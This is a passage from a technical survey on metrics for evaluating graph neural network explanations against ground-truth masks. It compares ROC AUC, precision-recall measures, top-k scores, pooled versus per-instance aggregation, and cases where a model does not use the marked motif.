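Each motif has six edges, so recall in the top six is also precision in the top six. For shoulder nodes, an ROC AUC of 0.98 goes with a six-edge explanation that is half wrong. (The standard deviation printed for that 0.98 is 0.91, which must be an error, because values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.)

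Adding true negatives lowers the false-positive rate only if the additional negatives are easy to rank. The rate is a proportion, so ten times as many negatives with the same spread of scores would leave it unchanged. Himmelhuber and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the large number of true negatives lowers the rate and makes the result too optimistic.

Their figures suggest that most of the negatives are indeed easy. For a shoulder node, the top 20 edges miss about one of the six house edges on average, so they include about 15 unimportant edges that outrank the missing one. An AUC of 0.98 means that only 2% of the pairs of a house edge and an unimportant edge are in the wrong order. For 15 such pairs to fit within that limit, there must be at least 125 unimportant edges. This estimate is rough because it treats averages as if they described one node, but it explains the scores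 well. With 125 unimportant edges, an average of two or three outrank each house edge, which is enough to push house edges out of the top six.

The results for cycle nodes support this reading. GNNExplainer does about as well on them as on shoulder nodes by recall in the top six and by PR AUC, but its ROC AUC is 0.71 instead of 0.98. The cycles are attached to a binary tree, where a node has few edges within three steps. If a cycle node has ten unimportant edges in its receptive field, an AUC of 0.71 means that about three of them outrank a typical cycle edge, roughly the same number as for shoulder nodes. The difference in ROC AUC between the two datasets may therefore come mostly from the size of the receptive field, rather than from GNNExplainer handling houses much better than cycles.

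The practical warning from Himmelhuber and colleagues still holds, even though the number of negatives alone does not explain the gap. Their PR AUCs also need careful interpretation, because with six positives and 125 negatives, prevalence is below 5%, so 0.51 is far better than chance. Some of the shortfall may also come from house edges that the network does not need, as they suspect.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

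Himmelhuber and colleagues propose PR AUC as the remedy, citing a bioinformatics paper, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015). Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. One classifier found half the positives at a false-positive rate of 0.16. With 1,000 negatives, it makes 500 correct detections and 160 false alarms, so its precision is about three-quarters. With 10,000 negatives, it makes 1,600 false alarms, and its precision falls to about a quarter. The ROC curve is the same in both cases, but the precision-recall curve is lower with 10,000 negatives.

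Saito and Rehmsmeier also simulated two classifiers with the same ROC AUC of 0.8, only one of which concentrated its positives at the very top of the ranking. The precision-recall curve clearly separated them. They then compared programs that search a worm's genome for genes of short regulatory RNAs, using real data with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest ROC AUC, 0.886, but a PR AUC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest PR AUC, 0.106, but an ROC AUC of 0.772.

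Richardson and colleagues do not dispute these calculations. Their objection is that the ROC curve hides nothing, because precision follows from the two rates and the prevalence π:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

A precision-recall curve describes a classifier at one prevalence, while the ROC curve describes it at any prevalence. One recommendation for people who care about the top of the ranking is a partial AUC. It covers the ROC curve only up to a chosen false-positive rate, such as 0.1, and is rescaled so that random rankings still score 0.5. In simulations, it distinguished the classifier that ranked well at the top from the one that didn't, at every prevalence.

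A partial AUC does not solve the problem of easy negatives, however. In the 100-edge graph, the ten unimportant edges at the top make up 10.6% of all unimportant edges, so no important edge appears before the false positive rate reaches the limit of 0.1, and the rescaled partial AUC is 0.47. It is also 0.47 with ten times as many unimportant edges. With 900 distant edges added, the same ten edges make up 1% of the unimportant edges, and the partial AUC rises to 0.95.

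McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that precision-recall is better for imbalanced data. They found 424 publications that make it, 167 of them without a citation. Of the other 257, 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim. Their own argument starts from a formula for each measure. In terms of a ranking of elements, the formulas are

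AUC = 1 − average of (share of negatives above the positive)

AP = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (share of negatives above the positive / share of all elements at or above it),

where both averages run over the positives. Unlike AUC, AP divides by how far down the list the positive is, so a mistake near the top, where few elements have appeared, weighs more. Prevalence appears in the AP formula, but it is the same for every explainer on a given mask. What distinguishes the two measures when they compare explainers is therefore the weight they give to different parts of the ranking.

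McDermott and colleagues illustrate this with the smallest possible repair to a ranking, swapping a positive with the negative directly above it. In the 20-edge example, with important edges at ranks 1, 2, 5 and 9, two such swaps are possible. Either one raises the AUC by 1/64, or 0.016. Moving the important edge at rank 5 up to rank 4 raises the AP by 0.038, while moving the one at rank 9 up to rank 8 raises it by 0.014.

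Their theorem states that the higher swap always gains more AP, which is too strong. If the positive that moves up from rank r + 1 to rank r is the j-th positive in the list, the AP of a mask with P positives rises by

j / (P × r × (r + 1)).

The gain in AP from moving a positive up one place shrinks with its rank but grows with the number of positives ranked above it. If the important edges in the 100-edge graph were at ranks 11 to 15 and 17, moving the edge at rank 11 up one place would add 0.0015 to the AP, while moving the edge at rank 17 up one place would add 0.0037. AP therefore favours the top of a ranking that starts well, but it rises only slightly with the first improvements to a ranking that starts badly.

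PLBind is good evidence that the disagreement between AUC and top-20 precision depends more on which part of the ranking each measures than on imbalance. LRI's AUC on PLBind was near chance, but most of its top 20 amino acids were correct. This is the largest disagreement among the four LRI datasets, even though PLBind has the highest prevalence, about 39%. The two measures can also rank explainers differently. With the Point Transformer network, BernMask had a marginally higher AUC (0.597) than LRI-Bernoulli (0.595), the version of LRI that tests whether the presence of a point matters. But only 59% of BernMask's top 20 amino acids were correct, compared with 73% for LRI-Bernoulli.

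McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between the metrics by how the scores will be used. They recommend AP when false positives near the top of the ranking are expensive, for example when a laboratory picks a few molecules for costly tests. They prefer AUC when missing a positive is the worse error, or when the use is not yet known.

Most people who read an attribution look only at the few highlighted atoms or edges, so a measure that weights the top ranks suits them better, whatever the prevalence. For someone checking that a model ignores a forbidden feature, an important element at rank 40 could be the one they are looking for. AUC suits them better, as does recall among as many top-ranked elements as they are willing to read.

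Even AP only approximates what someone who reads only the top few edges sees. In the 100-edge graph, AP is 0.247 although none of the top six edges is important, because AP gives partial credit for important edges lower in the ranking, which this reader never reaches.

### Chance levels and normalised AP

A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5 for any mask. For AP, the usual rule is that the chance level equals the prevalence, so an AP of 0.3 is far above chance if 2% of the elements are important and below chance if 40% are. An AP reported without the prevalence is therefore hard to judge.

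The rule is accurate for large candidate sets but not for small ones. Precision at a positive's rank counts the positive itself, so it can never be zero, and a lucky first place gives a precision of 1. For n elements with P positives, the expected AP of a random ranking is

(1/n) × [H + (n − H) × (P − 1)/(n − 1)], with H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

A random ranking has an average AP of 0.10 in the 100-edge graph, where the prevalence is 0.06. For a molecule with one boron atom among 25 atoms, the average is 0.15, nearly four times the prevalence. Many attribution benchmarks consist of small graphs like these, so an AP slightly above prevalence is no evidence that an explainer works. If an explainer gives every edge in the 100-edge graph the same score, standard software computes an AP of exactly 0.06, which is lower than the random average.

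Some researchers rescale AP or PR AUC so that prevalence becomes 0 and a perfect ranking stays at 1:

normalised AP = (AP − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence).

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for PR AUC because the important stretch covers 20% of the time series in some classes and 40% in others. Normalising makes such scores easier to read, but they still depend on prevalence. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the prevalence, dividing by it and rescaling as above, and PR AUC still changed with prevalence each time.

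In the 100-edge example, normalised AP also falls, from 0.20 to 0.03, when there are ten times as many unimportant edges, although the explainer separates important and unimportant edges equally well. The effect is smaller but still present at the prevalences Baer and colleagues use. An explainer whose false-positive rate is always the cube of its true-positive rate has an AUC of 0.75. Its normalised AP is 0.44 when 20% of the elements are important and 0.54 when 40% are. A gap of that size between short and long features could come entirely from the measure.

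The area under a precision-recall curve also depends on how it is calculated. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that straight lines correctly join the points of an ROC curve but not those of a precision-recall curve. Averaging the precision at each positive's rank avoids this problem, but a program that joins the points with straight lines can give a different area for the same ranking.

### Precision and Jaccard at k

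Measures computed on the top k elements describe most directly what a reader sees. Precision at k is the share of the top k elements that are important, and recall at k is the share of important elements that are in the top k. Jaccard at k divides the number of important elements in the top k by the number of elements in the top k, the mask, or both. In the 20-edge example, two of the top four edges are important, so precision and recall at 4 are both 0.5. Six edges are in the top four or the mask, so Jaccard is 2/6, or 0.33. Jaccard penalizes errors most because each wrong edge in the top four displaces an important one, and the denominator counts both.

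Easy negatives never reach the top k, so adding them doesn't change any of these values, but adding harder negatives does. In the 100-edge graph, precision at 16 is 6/16, or 0.38. Adding 900 distant edges leaves it unchanged, but having ten times as many unimportant edges lowers it to zero.

The length k also limits the score an explainer can reach. SynMol has 6.6 important atoms per molecule on average, so even a perfect explainer cannot average more than about 83% precision at 8. LRI-Gaussian, the version of LRI that disturbs the positions of points, had an AUC of 0.99 with the DGCNN network, and its precision was 98% at 5 but 77% at 8. This limit accounts for most of the gap between 77% and 100%. If k is smaller than the mask, precision can reach 1, but recall and Jaccard cannot.

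Setting k to the size of the mask removes the ceiling. The *Zorro* experiments do this by cutting the other explainers' rankings to five nodes, the size of a house motif. But Himmelhuber and colleagues object that this gives the explainer information it would not have in practice. Miao and colleagues avoid using the size of each mask by fixing k in advance for a whole dataset. The most useful k is the number of elements a person would inspect.

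Researchers increasingly report a measure at k alongside AUC. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, use Jaccard at k and AUC for networks whose predictions split exactly into contributions from each node. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, score words in film and restaurant reviews by AUC, AP and recall at k to test whether training a classifier to agree with human annotators changes which words it relies on. When they trained it on one type of attribution, AUC changed little or not at all for most other types, and the results for AP and recall at k were similar. Their finding therefore probably doesn't depend on how a single measure weights the ranking.

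## AUC per instance, per batch and over the whole test set

Papers usually report a single AUC for each explainer and dataset. For a per-instance AUC, the evaluator compares positives with negatives within each test instance and averages the results. For a pooled AUC, the evaluator combines the elements of all test instances into one list and computes one AUC. For a per-batch AUC, the evaluator pools the elements within each group of instances, often 64 or 128, and averages the AUCs over the groups. These methods can give very different values for the same explanations, because pooled and per-batch AUCs also compare elements from different instances.

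### Undefined and noisy values

One practical reason to pool instances is that some have no AUC of their own. In the boron task of Proszewska and colleagues, only about one molecule in 45 has a per-instance AUC, because the others contain no boron. A batch of molecules is much more likely to contain both important and unimportant atoms, which AUC requires.

Per-instance AUCs are also coarse when there are only one or two positives. In a molecule with one important atom and 24 unimportant ones, the AUC can take only 25 values (without ties), and a random ranking is equally likely to produce any of them. The standard deviation of a random ranking's AUC is

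√((P + N + 1) / (12 × P × N)),

which is 0.30 for this molecule. With two important atoms out of 25 it is 0.22. If the evaluator pools 64 molecules with one important atom each, there are 64 positives and 1,536 negatives, and the standard deviation falls to 0.037.

Averaging per-instance AUCs reduces the noise as well as pooling does. The mean of 64 separate AUCs, each with a standard deviation of 0.30, has a standard deviation of 0.30/8, or 0.038. So although noise makes the AUC of a single molecule unreliable, it is a poor reason to pool. The advantage of pooling is that it includes instances with no AUC of their own, by comparing their elements with those of other instances.

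### The comparisons in a pooled AUC

*Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* (Tafvizi, Avci and Sundararajan, 2022) shows how to split an AUC into parts. The paper studies ordinary classifiers, such as one that predicts loan defaults, but the argument applies equally to explanations. An AUC is a sum over pairs of one positive and one negative element, not over single elements, so an evaluator can group the pairs in any convenient way.

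Suppose instance i has Pᵢ positives and instance j has Nⱼ negatives. They form Pᵢ × Nⱼ pairs. Let Aᵢⱼ be the AUC of instance i's positives against instance j's negatives. With P positives and N negatives in total, adding up the correctly ordered pairs and dividing by P × N gives

pooled AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Pᵢ × Nⱼ) / (P × N) × Aᵢⱼ.

The terms with i = j contain the per-instance AUCs. All other terms compare positives in one instance with negatives in another.

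If B instances each have p positives and n negatives, there are (B × p) × (B × n) positive-negative pairs altogether, of which B × p × n are within an instance. The share of pairs within an instance is therefore 1/B, which is 1.6% for a batch of 64, 0.8% for a batch of 128 and 0.1% for a test set of 1,000.

A pooled AUC can still be a useful measure of ranking within instances despite this small share. If positives have the same score distribution in every instance, and so do negatives, it makes no difference whether the two elements of a pair come from the same graph, so the pooled and per-instance AUCs agree apart from noise. They can diverge when scores are generally higher in some instances than in others.

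For example, an explainer might give one positive edge in graph A a score of 0.9 and two negative edges 0.8 and 0.7. In graph B, the positive edge scores 0.3 and the negative edges score 0.2 and 0.1. The correctly ordered pairs are:

| | Negatives in A (0.8, 0.7) | Negatives in B (0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in A (0.9) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Positive in B (0.3) | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Both graphs have a perfect ranking, so the per-instance AUC is 1.0. The pooled AUC is 6/8, or 0.75, because both negatives in graph A outrank the positive in graph B.

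Tafvizi and colleagues found the same pattern in their loan data, where each loan has a grade from A (safest) to G (riskiest). Their classifier easily ranks defaulted grade-G loans above repaid grade-A loans. But it misranks nearly every pair of a defaulted grade-A loan and a repaid grade-G loan, because it generally gives grade-G loans higher scores.

Pooled AUC can fall when the ranking within an instance improves. In an example from Tafvizi and colleagues, three groups each have one positive and one negative. Two groups are ordered correctly and the third is not, so the average AUC within groups is 2/3, while the pooled AUC is 8/9. Raising the third group's positive from 0.2 to 0.7 and its negative from 0.3 to 0.6 corrects the order, and the average within groups rises to 1. But the pooled AUC drops to 7/9, because the third group's negative now scores higher than the positives in the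 other two groups.

### High pooled AUCs without any ranking

The error can also favour the explainer. Suppose an explainer scores all ten elements of one graph 0.9 and all ten elements of another 0.1. The first graph has eight positives and the second has one. Every pair within each graph is tied, so the per-instance AUC is 0.5.

Pooling the graphs gives nine positives and 11 negatives, or 99 pairs. The 25 pairs within graphs are ties and count as half each, which adds 12.5. The eight positives in the first graph score above the nine negatives in the second, which adds 72 correct pairs. The positive in the second graph scores below both negatives in the first, which adds none. The pooled AUC is 84.5/99, or 0.85, although the explainer gives all elements of the same graph the same score.

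This could easily happen in a benchmark where only some instances contain the motif. Imagine an "explainer" that gives every atom in a molecule the model's predicted probability that the molecule contains the pattern. It explains nothing. If the model is nearly perfect, though, atoms in molecules with the pattern score about 1 and all other atoms score about 0. Every important atom then outranks all the atoms in molecules without the pattern and ties with the unimportant atoms in molecules that have it. The shares that Proszewska and colleagues report for their tasks imply roughly these values, assuming that molecules with and without the pattern are about the same size:

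| Task | Molecules with important atoms | Per-instance AUC | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 2.2% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Phosphorus | 13.3% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Patterns that disturb drug screens | 32.9% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Indole | 36.7% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Halogen | 55.9% | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The high values in the last column measure how well the model classifies molecules. They rise as molecules with the pattern become rarer, because more of the negatives come from molecules that the model has correctly classified as lacking it. Proszewska and colleagues avoid this problem by using AUC only for molecules with a marked substructure.

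Instances without a motif can also lower a pooled AUC unfairly. Proszewska and colleagues observed that, in molecules without the motif, one explainer gave all atoms scores near 0 while another gave them all scores around 4.5. Both explanations are correct, since no atom stands out in either. But if scores are pooled across molecules, the atoms scored around 4.5 would outrank any lower-scoring important atom in another molecule.

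### What batching does and does not fix

A per-batch AUC has the same problems, because nearly all of its comparisons are also between instances. It does not reduce class imbalance either, since a random batch has, on average, about the same prevalence as the set it comes from. In the boron task, about 4.1% of atoms are important in molecules that contain boron, but only about 0.09% are across all molecules. Boron-free molecules add only negatives to a batch, which makes positives rarer.

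Batching does not always prevent undefined values. If 2.2% of molecules contain boron, a random batch of 64 has none about 24% of the time. For batches of 32 the figure is nearly half, and for batches of 128 it is about 6%. The evaluator must then skip the batch or invent a value for it. Another 35% of batches of 64 have exactly one molecule with boron, and usually just one boron atom. That atom is ranked against roughly 2,200 others, of which only about 33 are in its own molecule.

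The batch size also affects the score. Suppose all instances have the same composition, the average AUC within instances is a, and the average AUC for comparisons between instances is c. The expected AUC of a batch of B instances is

(a + (B − 1) × c) / B.

With a = 1 and c = 0.7, the expected AUC is 0.85 for a batch of two, 0.74 for a batch of eight, and about 0.70 for a batch of 64. Doubling the batch size from 64 to 128 barely changes the expected AUC, so the choice of batch size makes little difference for full batches of the usual sizes.

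An incomplete last batch can affect the average more. With 130 instances and a batch size of 64, the last batch has only two instances but counts as much as each full batch. If the AUC is 0.705 for each full batch and 0.85 for the last one, the average is 0.75. With a batch size of 65, there are two full batches and the average is 0.70. Weighting each batch by its number of positive-negative pairs would nearly remove this difference.

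The order of the instances can have a much larger effect. Suppose the test file lists all molecules with boron first, and the evaluator does not shuffle it. Apart from the batch at the boundary, each batch contains only molecules with boron or only molecules without it. The explainer that copies the model's prediction gets 0.5 on each batch of boron molecules, and the AUC is undefined on the boron-free batches. After shuffling, the same explainer gets about 0.99 on a typical batch that contains boron, even though the explanations and masks are identical.

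### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying all scores in one instance by a positive number leaves that instance's AUC unchanged, but it can change a pooled or per-batch AUC. In graphs A and B, dividing each graph's scores by its highest score gives both positives a score of 1 and all four negatives lower scores. The pooled AUC rises from 0.75 to 1. Doing the same for the graphs with constant scores of 0.9 and 0.1 makes every score equal to 1, and the pooled AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.5. In both examples, the pooled value now matches the per-instance value.

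But this rescaling fails when some instances have no motif. An explainer might correctly give every atom in such a molecule a tiny score, with a maximum of 0.001. Dividing by the maximum turns 0.001 into 1, so an irrelevant atom ties with the highest-scoring atoms in the test set.

Dividing by the sum of the scores has a different side effect, because it spreads the same total over more atoms in some molecules than in others. Suppose 20 important atoms in a large molecule get 0.05 each, while the other atoms get 0. In a small molecule, the only important atom gets 0.4 and six unimportant atoms get 0.1 each. The ranking within each molecule is perfect, but in a pooled list, the small molecule's six unimportant atoms outrank all 20 important atoms in the large molecule.

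### Conventions in papers and software

Like McCloskey and colleagues, Matuszek and colleagues average per-instance AUCs. They average over molecules that contain the motif, but leave out those that consist entirely of it because AUC is undefined for them.

Quantus, a Python library for evaluating explanations, also scores each instance separately. It returns a list of AUCs and combines them only if the user asks. Its AUC function processes instances in batches, of 64 by default, but does not pool the elements within a batch. The documentation gives no rule for masks that lack positives or negatives.

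The code in xaitimesynth's *Metrics*, part of a library for synthetic time series, computes a separate AUC for each channel of each series (a channel might be the readings from one sensor). By default, it averages all these AUCs. If a channel has no positives or no negatives, the code sets its AUC to 0.5, without a stated reason.

Filling in 0.5 for a channel with no positives pulls a good explainer's average towards chance. If the important stretch is in only one of five channels, a perfect explainer gets 1 for that channel and 0.5 for each of the others, for an average of 0.6. For the area under the precision-recall curve, the program fills in 0 instead, so the same explainer averages 0.2. Users can avoid this by selecting the channels to score, but they have to know about the problem already, because a filled-in 0.5 looks the same as a measured one.

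Scoring channels separately also hides errors in how the explainer ranks one channel against another. An explainer could give an irrelevant channel scores ten times as high as the relevant channel's and still get an AUC of 1 on the relevant channel. This is a serious error for someone who wants to know which sensor mattered. The channels belong to one instance and one prediction, so a single AUC over all of them would be a better measure here.

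The graph explainer papers that later work most often follows are less clear about how they aggregate AUC. In the GSAT experiments, Miao and colleagues report "explanation ROC AUC" and cite the GNNExplainer and PGExplainer papers for it, but they do not state whether they average over graphs or batches, or pool the test set. They list a training batch size of 128, or 256 for graphs made from handwritten digits, but this does not show how they computed the AUC.

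The supplement to Luo and colleagues' PGExplainer paper also reports AUCs without saying how the group combined instances. Neither group needed to pool instances to avoid undefined AUCs on BA-2motifs or MUTAG, because every graph they tested there has a marked motif.

| Source | How AUC combines instances | Instances without an AUC |
|---|---|---|
| McCloskey and colleagues | average over molecules | not applicable to their positive examples |
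| Matuszek and colleagues | average over molecules with the motif | excluded, with the reason given |
| Quantus | one AUC per instance, in a list | no documented rule |
| xaitimesynth | average over series and channels | counted as 0.5, no reason given |
| Miao and colleagues (GSAT) | not stated | left out of the MUTAG test |
| Luo and colleagues | not stated | left out of the MUTAG test |

Luo and colleagues trained PGExplainer on one to 30 instances and found that its AUC on test instances rose with the number of training instances. They don't say whether they averaged AUC over instances or pooled the edges, which affects what readers can conclude. If they averaged, PGExplainer learned to rank edges better within each graph. If they pooled, the rise could also mean that its scores became more comparable between graphs.

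### When scores should be comparable between instances

Comparing scores across instances is fair if people will use the scores that way. A chemist who highlights every atom with a score above 0.5 needs that threshold to work for all molecules. Someone who ranks the atoms of a whole library to decide which substructures to test first also needs scores that are comparable across molecules. For graphs A and B, no single threshold can separate the positives from the negatives, and the pooled AUC of 0.75 correctly reflects this.

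PGExplainer and GSAT each score all instances with one trained network, whereas GNNExplainer learns a separate mask for each instance, and nothing in its training aligns those masks with each other. PGExplainer may therefore get a higher AUC than GNNExplainer when edges are pooled across graphs, even if both rank the edges within each graph equally well. This advantage matters to someone who applies one threshold to many graphs, but not to someone who reads one explanation at a time.

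The comparison is also unfair when the scores refer to different classes. Many evaluators explain the class the model predicted. For a molecule with boron, the scores then measure support for "boron", and for a molecule without it, they measure support for "no boron". A pooled AUC counts a high-scoring carbon atom in the second molecule as a mistake whenever it outranks a boron atom, even though its high score is not a mistake.

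An evaluator interested in both uses can report AUC separately for comparisons within instances and between instances. Tafvizi and colleagues use a similar breakdown to find the sources of a classifier's errors. In their loan data, pairs in which both loans have grade C make up 9% of all pairs and have an AUC of 0.56. Pairs of a defaulted grade-A loan and a repaid grade-G loan have an AUC near zero but make up only 1% of all pairs, so the grade-C pairs contain about four times as many errors. For explanations, a high AUC within instances and a low AUC between them would show that the explainer ranks well within each instance but its scores lack a common scale across instances.

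### Averages that stay within instances

The per-instance average suits people who read one explanation at a time. The evaluator should report how many instances had no AUC and why. In the boron task, the test set is a random tenth of the 50,000 molecules, and only about 110 of those 5,000 molecules would have an AUC. That is enough for a usable average, since a random explainer's average would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 with one boron atom per molecule.

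Replacing the missing values with 0.5 would make the result almost meaningless. A perfect explainer would get 1 on 2.2% of the molecules and 0.5 on the rest, for an average of 0.51, while a random explainer would average 0.50.

A per-instance average gives every instance the same weight, however many elements it has. If the evaluator would rather weight every comparison equally, there is a way to do so without mixing instances: count the correctly ordered pairs within each instance, add the counts, and divide by the total number of pairs within instances,

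within-instance AUC = Σᵢ (Pᵢ × Nᵢ × Aᵢᵢ) / Σᵢ (Pᵢ × Nᵢ).

Instances with no positives or no negatives contribute no pairs, so they need no special rule. The result does not depend on batches, shuffling or the scale of the scores in each instance. However, large instances dominate the result. A graph with ten positives and 90 negatives has 900 pairs, a hundred times as many as a graph with one positive and nine negatives.

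An evaluator can also compute a separate AUC for each class of instance. In BA-2motifs, this would show whether an explainer finds houses more easily than rings. Pooling within each class avoids comparing molecules that contain the pattern with molecules that don't, so the explainer that copies the model's predictions loses most of its advantage. But differences of scale within a class remain. If graphs A and B belonged to the same class, their pooled AUC would still be 0.75.

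Evaluators who keep per-batch AUC can include at least one instance of the rare class in every batch. This prevents undefined AUCs, but nearly all comparisons are still between instances.

### A separate test for instances without important elements

Per-instance AUC leaves out instances without a motif, so it doesn't measure how the explainer scores them. An explainer could highlight a random group of atoms in every boron-free molecule, and so mislead a chemist, without lowering its per-instance AUC. Proszewska and colleagues therefore score these molecules with a separate test. They argue that the scores should be uniform because no atom is more important than any other.

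Their test checks for outliers among the scores in a molecule. It uses the first and third quartiles of the scores, Q1 and Q3, and the distance between them, the interquartile range (IQR). The explanation gets 1 if every score lies between Q1 − 1.5 × IQR and Q3 + 1.5 × IQR, and 0 otherwise. The test does not depend on the level of the scores, so an explainer that gives all atoms 0 and one that gives them all 4.5 both get 1.

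An explainer that gives every atom the same score in every molecule passes every time. Its AUC on molecules with the pattern would be 0.5. Proszewska and colleagues also average the results of the two tests, which gives such an explainer 0.75. That is higher than any real explainer's average in their main comparison, which covers GIN, their most accurate type of network:

| Explainer (scores for atoms) | Outlier test, molecules without the pattern | AUC, molecules with the pattern | Average |
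|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Deconvolution | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Same score for every atom (calculated) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation has the highest AUC of all and deconvolution's is barely above chance, yet deconvolution has the higher average. Showing the two results side by side is informative, but averaging them gives explainers credit for finding nothing.

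The outlier test also misses some explanations that are far from uniform. If an explainer gives ten of 34 atoms a score of 1 and the others 0, then Q1 is 0 and Q3 is 1, and no score is an outlier. The explanation passes even though it highlights a large group of atoms in a molecule where nothing should stand out. Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 also pass almost every time. Conversely, if 33 atoms score exactly 4.5 and one scores 4.5001, the IQR is 0 and the explanation fails. The test is good at detecting one or a few atoms that stand out, which is the likely error in the boron task, but less suited to patterns that cover a third of the molecule.

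Matuszek and colleagues applied the same test to hand-built networks, with up to 10,000 motif-free molecules for each of 14 motifs. Every explainer they tested this way except PGExplainer passed on every molecule. PGExplainer failed on one molecule out of 140,000, on a motif for which it had learned a partly successful rule for finding the important atoms. It passed every time on motifs where its AUC had fallen to 0.5.

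## When the model does not use the marked elements

An AUC against a ground-truth mask measures agreement with the mask. Reading it as a measure of faithfulness takes an argument that connects the mask to the model:

1. The mask marks the elements that determine the label.
2. The model predicts the label well.
3. Therefore the model uses the marked elements.
4. A faithful explanation ranks the elements that the model uses above all others.
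5. Therefore a faithful explanation ranks the marked elements first and gets a high AUC.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an accurate model uses the marked elements, because a model can often get every label right by some other rule. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that faithful explanations get high AUCs, and an unfaithful one could too. For example, a program that searches each graph for houses scores 1.0 on BA-Shapes without running the model.

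Sometimes the mask marks elements that do not determine the label. Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) point out in *DT+GNN* that several papers, including the PGExplainer paper, use a dataset of 4,337 molecules called Mutagenicity but refer to it as MUTAG. The original MUTAG has only 188 molecules, and all of them contain an NO₂ group, so a mask of NO₂ groups marks atoms that cannot separate the two classes. Müller and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on the original MUTAG with a rule that ignores NO₂ and counts atoms with three well-connected neighbours.

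### A house recognised by its triangle

Suppose a network recognises a house by its triangle, which consists of the two roof edges and the edge beneath them. The house has six edges and the graph has 94 others. An explanation that gives the three triangle edges a score of 1 and all other edges 0 describes this network exactly. Against the house mask, the triangle edges outrank all 94 unmarked edges, and the other three house edges tie with them:

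AUC = (3 × 94 + ½ × 3 × 94) / (6 × 94) = 0.75.

An explanation that marks the whole house scores 1.0, although the network ignores half of what it marks.

When an explainer produces graded scores, the AUC also depends on how it orders the edges that the network doesn't use. If the triangle comes first, the AUC is 1.0 when the rest of the house comes next and 0.5 when the rest of the house comes last. Both rankings put the edges that the network uses at the top, so they are equally faithful.

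Correcting the mask helps less than one might expect:

| Explanation | AUC, house as mask | AUC, triangle as mask | AP, house as mask | AP, triangle as mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle only | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Whole house | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The exact explanation loses 0.25 in AUC when scored against the wrong mask, while the oversized one loses less than 0.02 against the right mask because of the 94 easy negatives. The surplus edges lower AP much more than they lower AUC.

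Himmelhuber and colleagues found that a real network can behave much like this one. They trained a three-layer graph convolutional network (GCN) on BA-Shapes, gave it only part of a node's surroundings, and measured the entropy of its prediction. Entropy is 0 when the network puts all its probability on one class, and it rises as the probability is spread more evenly across classes. For left shoulder nodes, the network predicted the correct class in nearly all cases, with similarly low entropy, whether it was given the whole house, only the triangle, or only the square.

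They also compared the house with two trivial inputs, the whole receptive field and the explained node by itself:

| Input to the network | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Whole receptive field | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Explained node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For top nodes, the network is almost as uncertain when given the house as when given the node alone. For shoulder nodes, the receptive field does slightly better than the house. The house is clearly better than both the node alone and the receptive field only for bottom nodes, so a single mask for all house nodes is hard to defend.

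Himmelhuber and colleagues propose a motif search as a remedy. The evaluator tries several candidate motifs around the explained node, measures entropy and accuracy for each, and uses the best one as the mask for that class and network. This ties the mask to the model, but it has two weaknesses. First, a motif cut out of its graph is an unusual input, so a motif that suffices on its own may not be what the network uses in the full graph. For example, a shoulder node has at least three edges in the full graph but only two in an isolated triangle. Second, GNNExplainer also looks for a subgraph that gives the prediction low entropy, so choosing the mask by the same criterion gives GNNExplainer an advantage over explainers that work differently.

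### The pitfalls that Faber and colleagues describe

The best-known critique of these benchmarks is *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, in which Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) object to benchmarks that let a network succeed without using the motif. They still recommend synthetic benchmarks with known ground truth, because tests that delete parts of a graph also have problems. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises the pitfalls they identify.

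**Redundant evidence.** If part of a motif is enough for a correct prediction, we shouldn't expect an explainer to find all of it. The triangle is one example, and Müller and colleagues found another in Tree-Cycles. Their network, DT+GNN, consists of decision trees, which makes its learned rule readable. Almost no node in the dataset's binary tree has exactly two neighbours, while most ring nodes do. DT+GNN learned to identify ring nodes by whether their neighbours have two neighbours each. It classified every test node correctly after two layers, too few for any node to receive information from the whole ring.

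Two layers reach only four of the ring's six edges. An explanation that marks exactly those four has an AUC of 5/6, or 0.83, against the usual mask, even though the explainer made no error.

A network can give one answer by default and change it only when it finds evidence for the other. The default answer then comes from bias terms, which are constants in the network, so there is nothing in the input to highlight. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024) show algebraically in *GOAt* that a GCN's output is still non-zero when every edge and node feature is zero.

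BA-2motifs has two motifs, the house and the ring, but DT+GNN learned only the house. It predicts "house" if it detects at least five house nodes and "ring" otherwise. Its explanations marked the full house in one example but only one of the five ring nodes in another. On such a network, an explainer that ranks houses perfectly and rings at random would have an average AUC of about 0.75. A much higher AUC would mean either that the network does use rings or that the explainer highlights rings the network does not use, and AUC alone cannot distinguish these cases.

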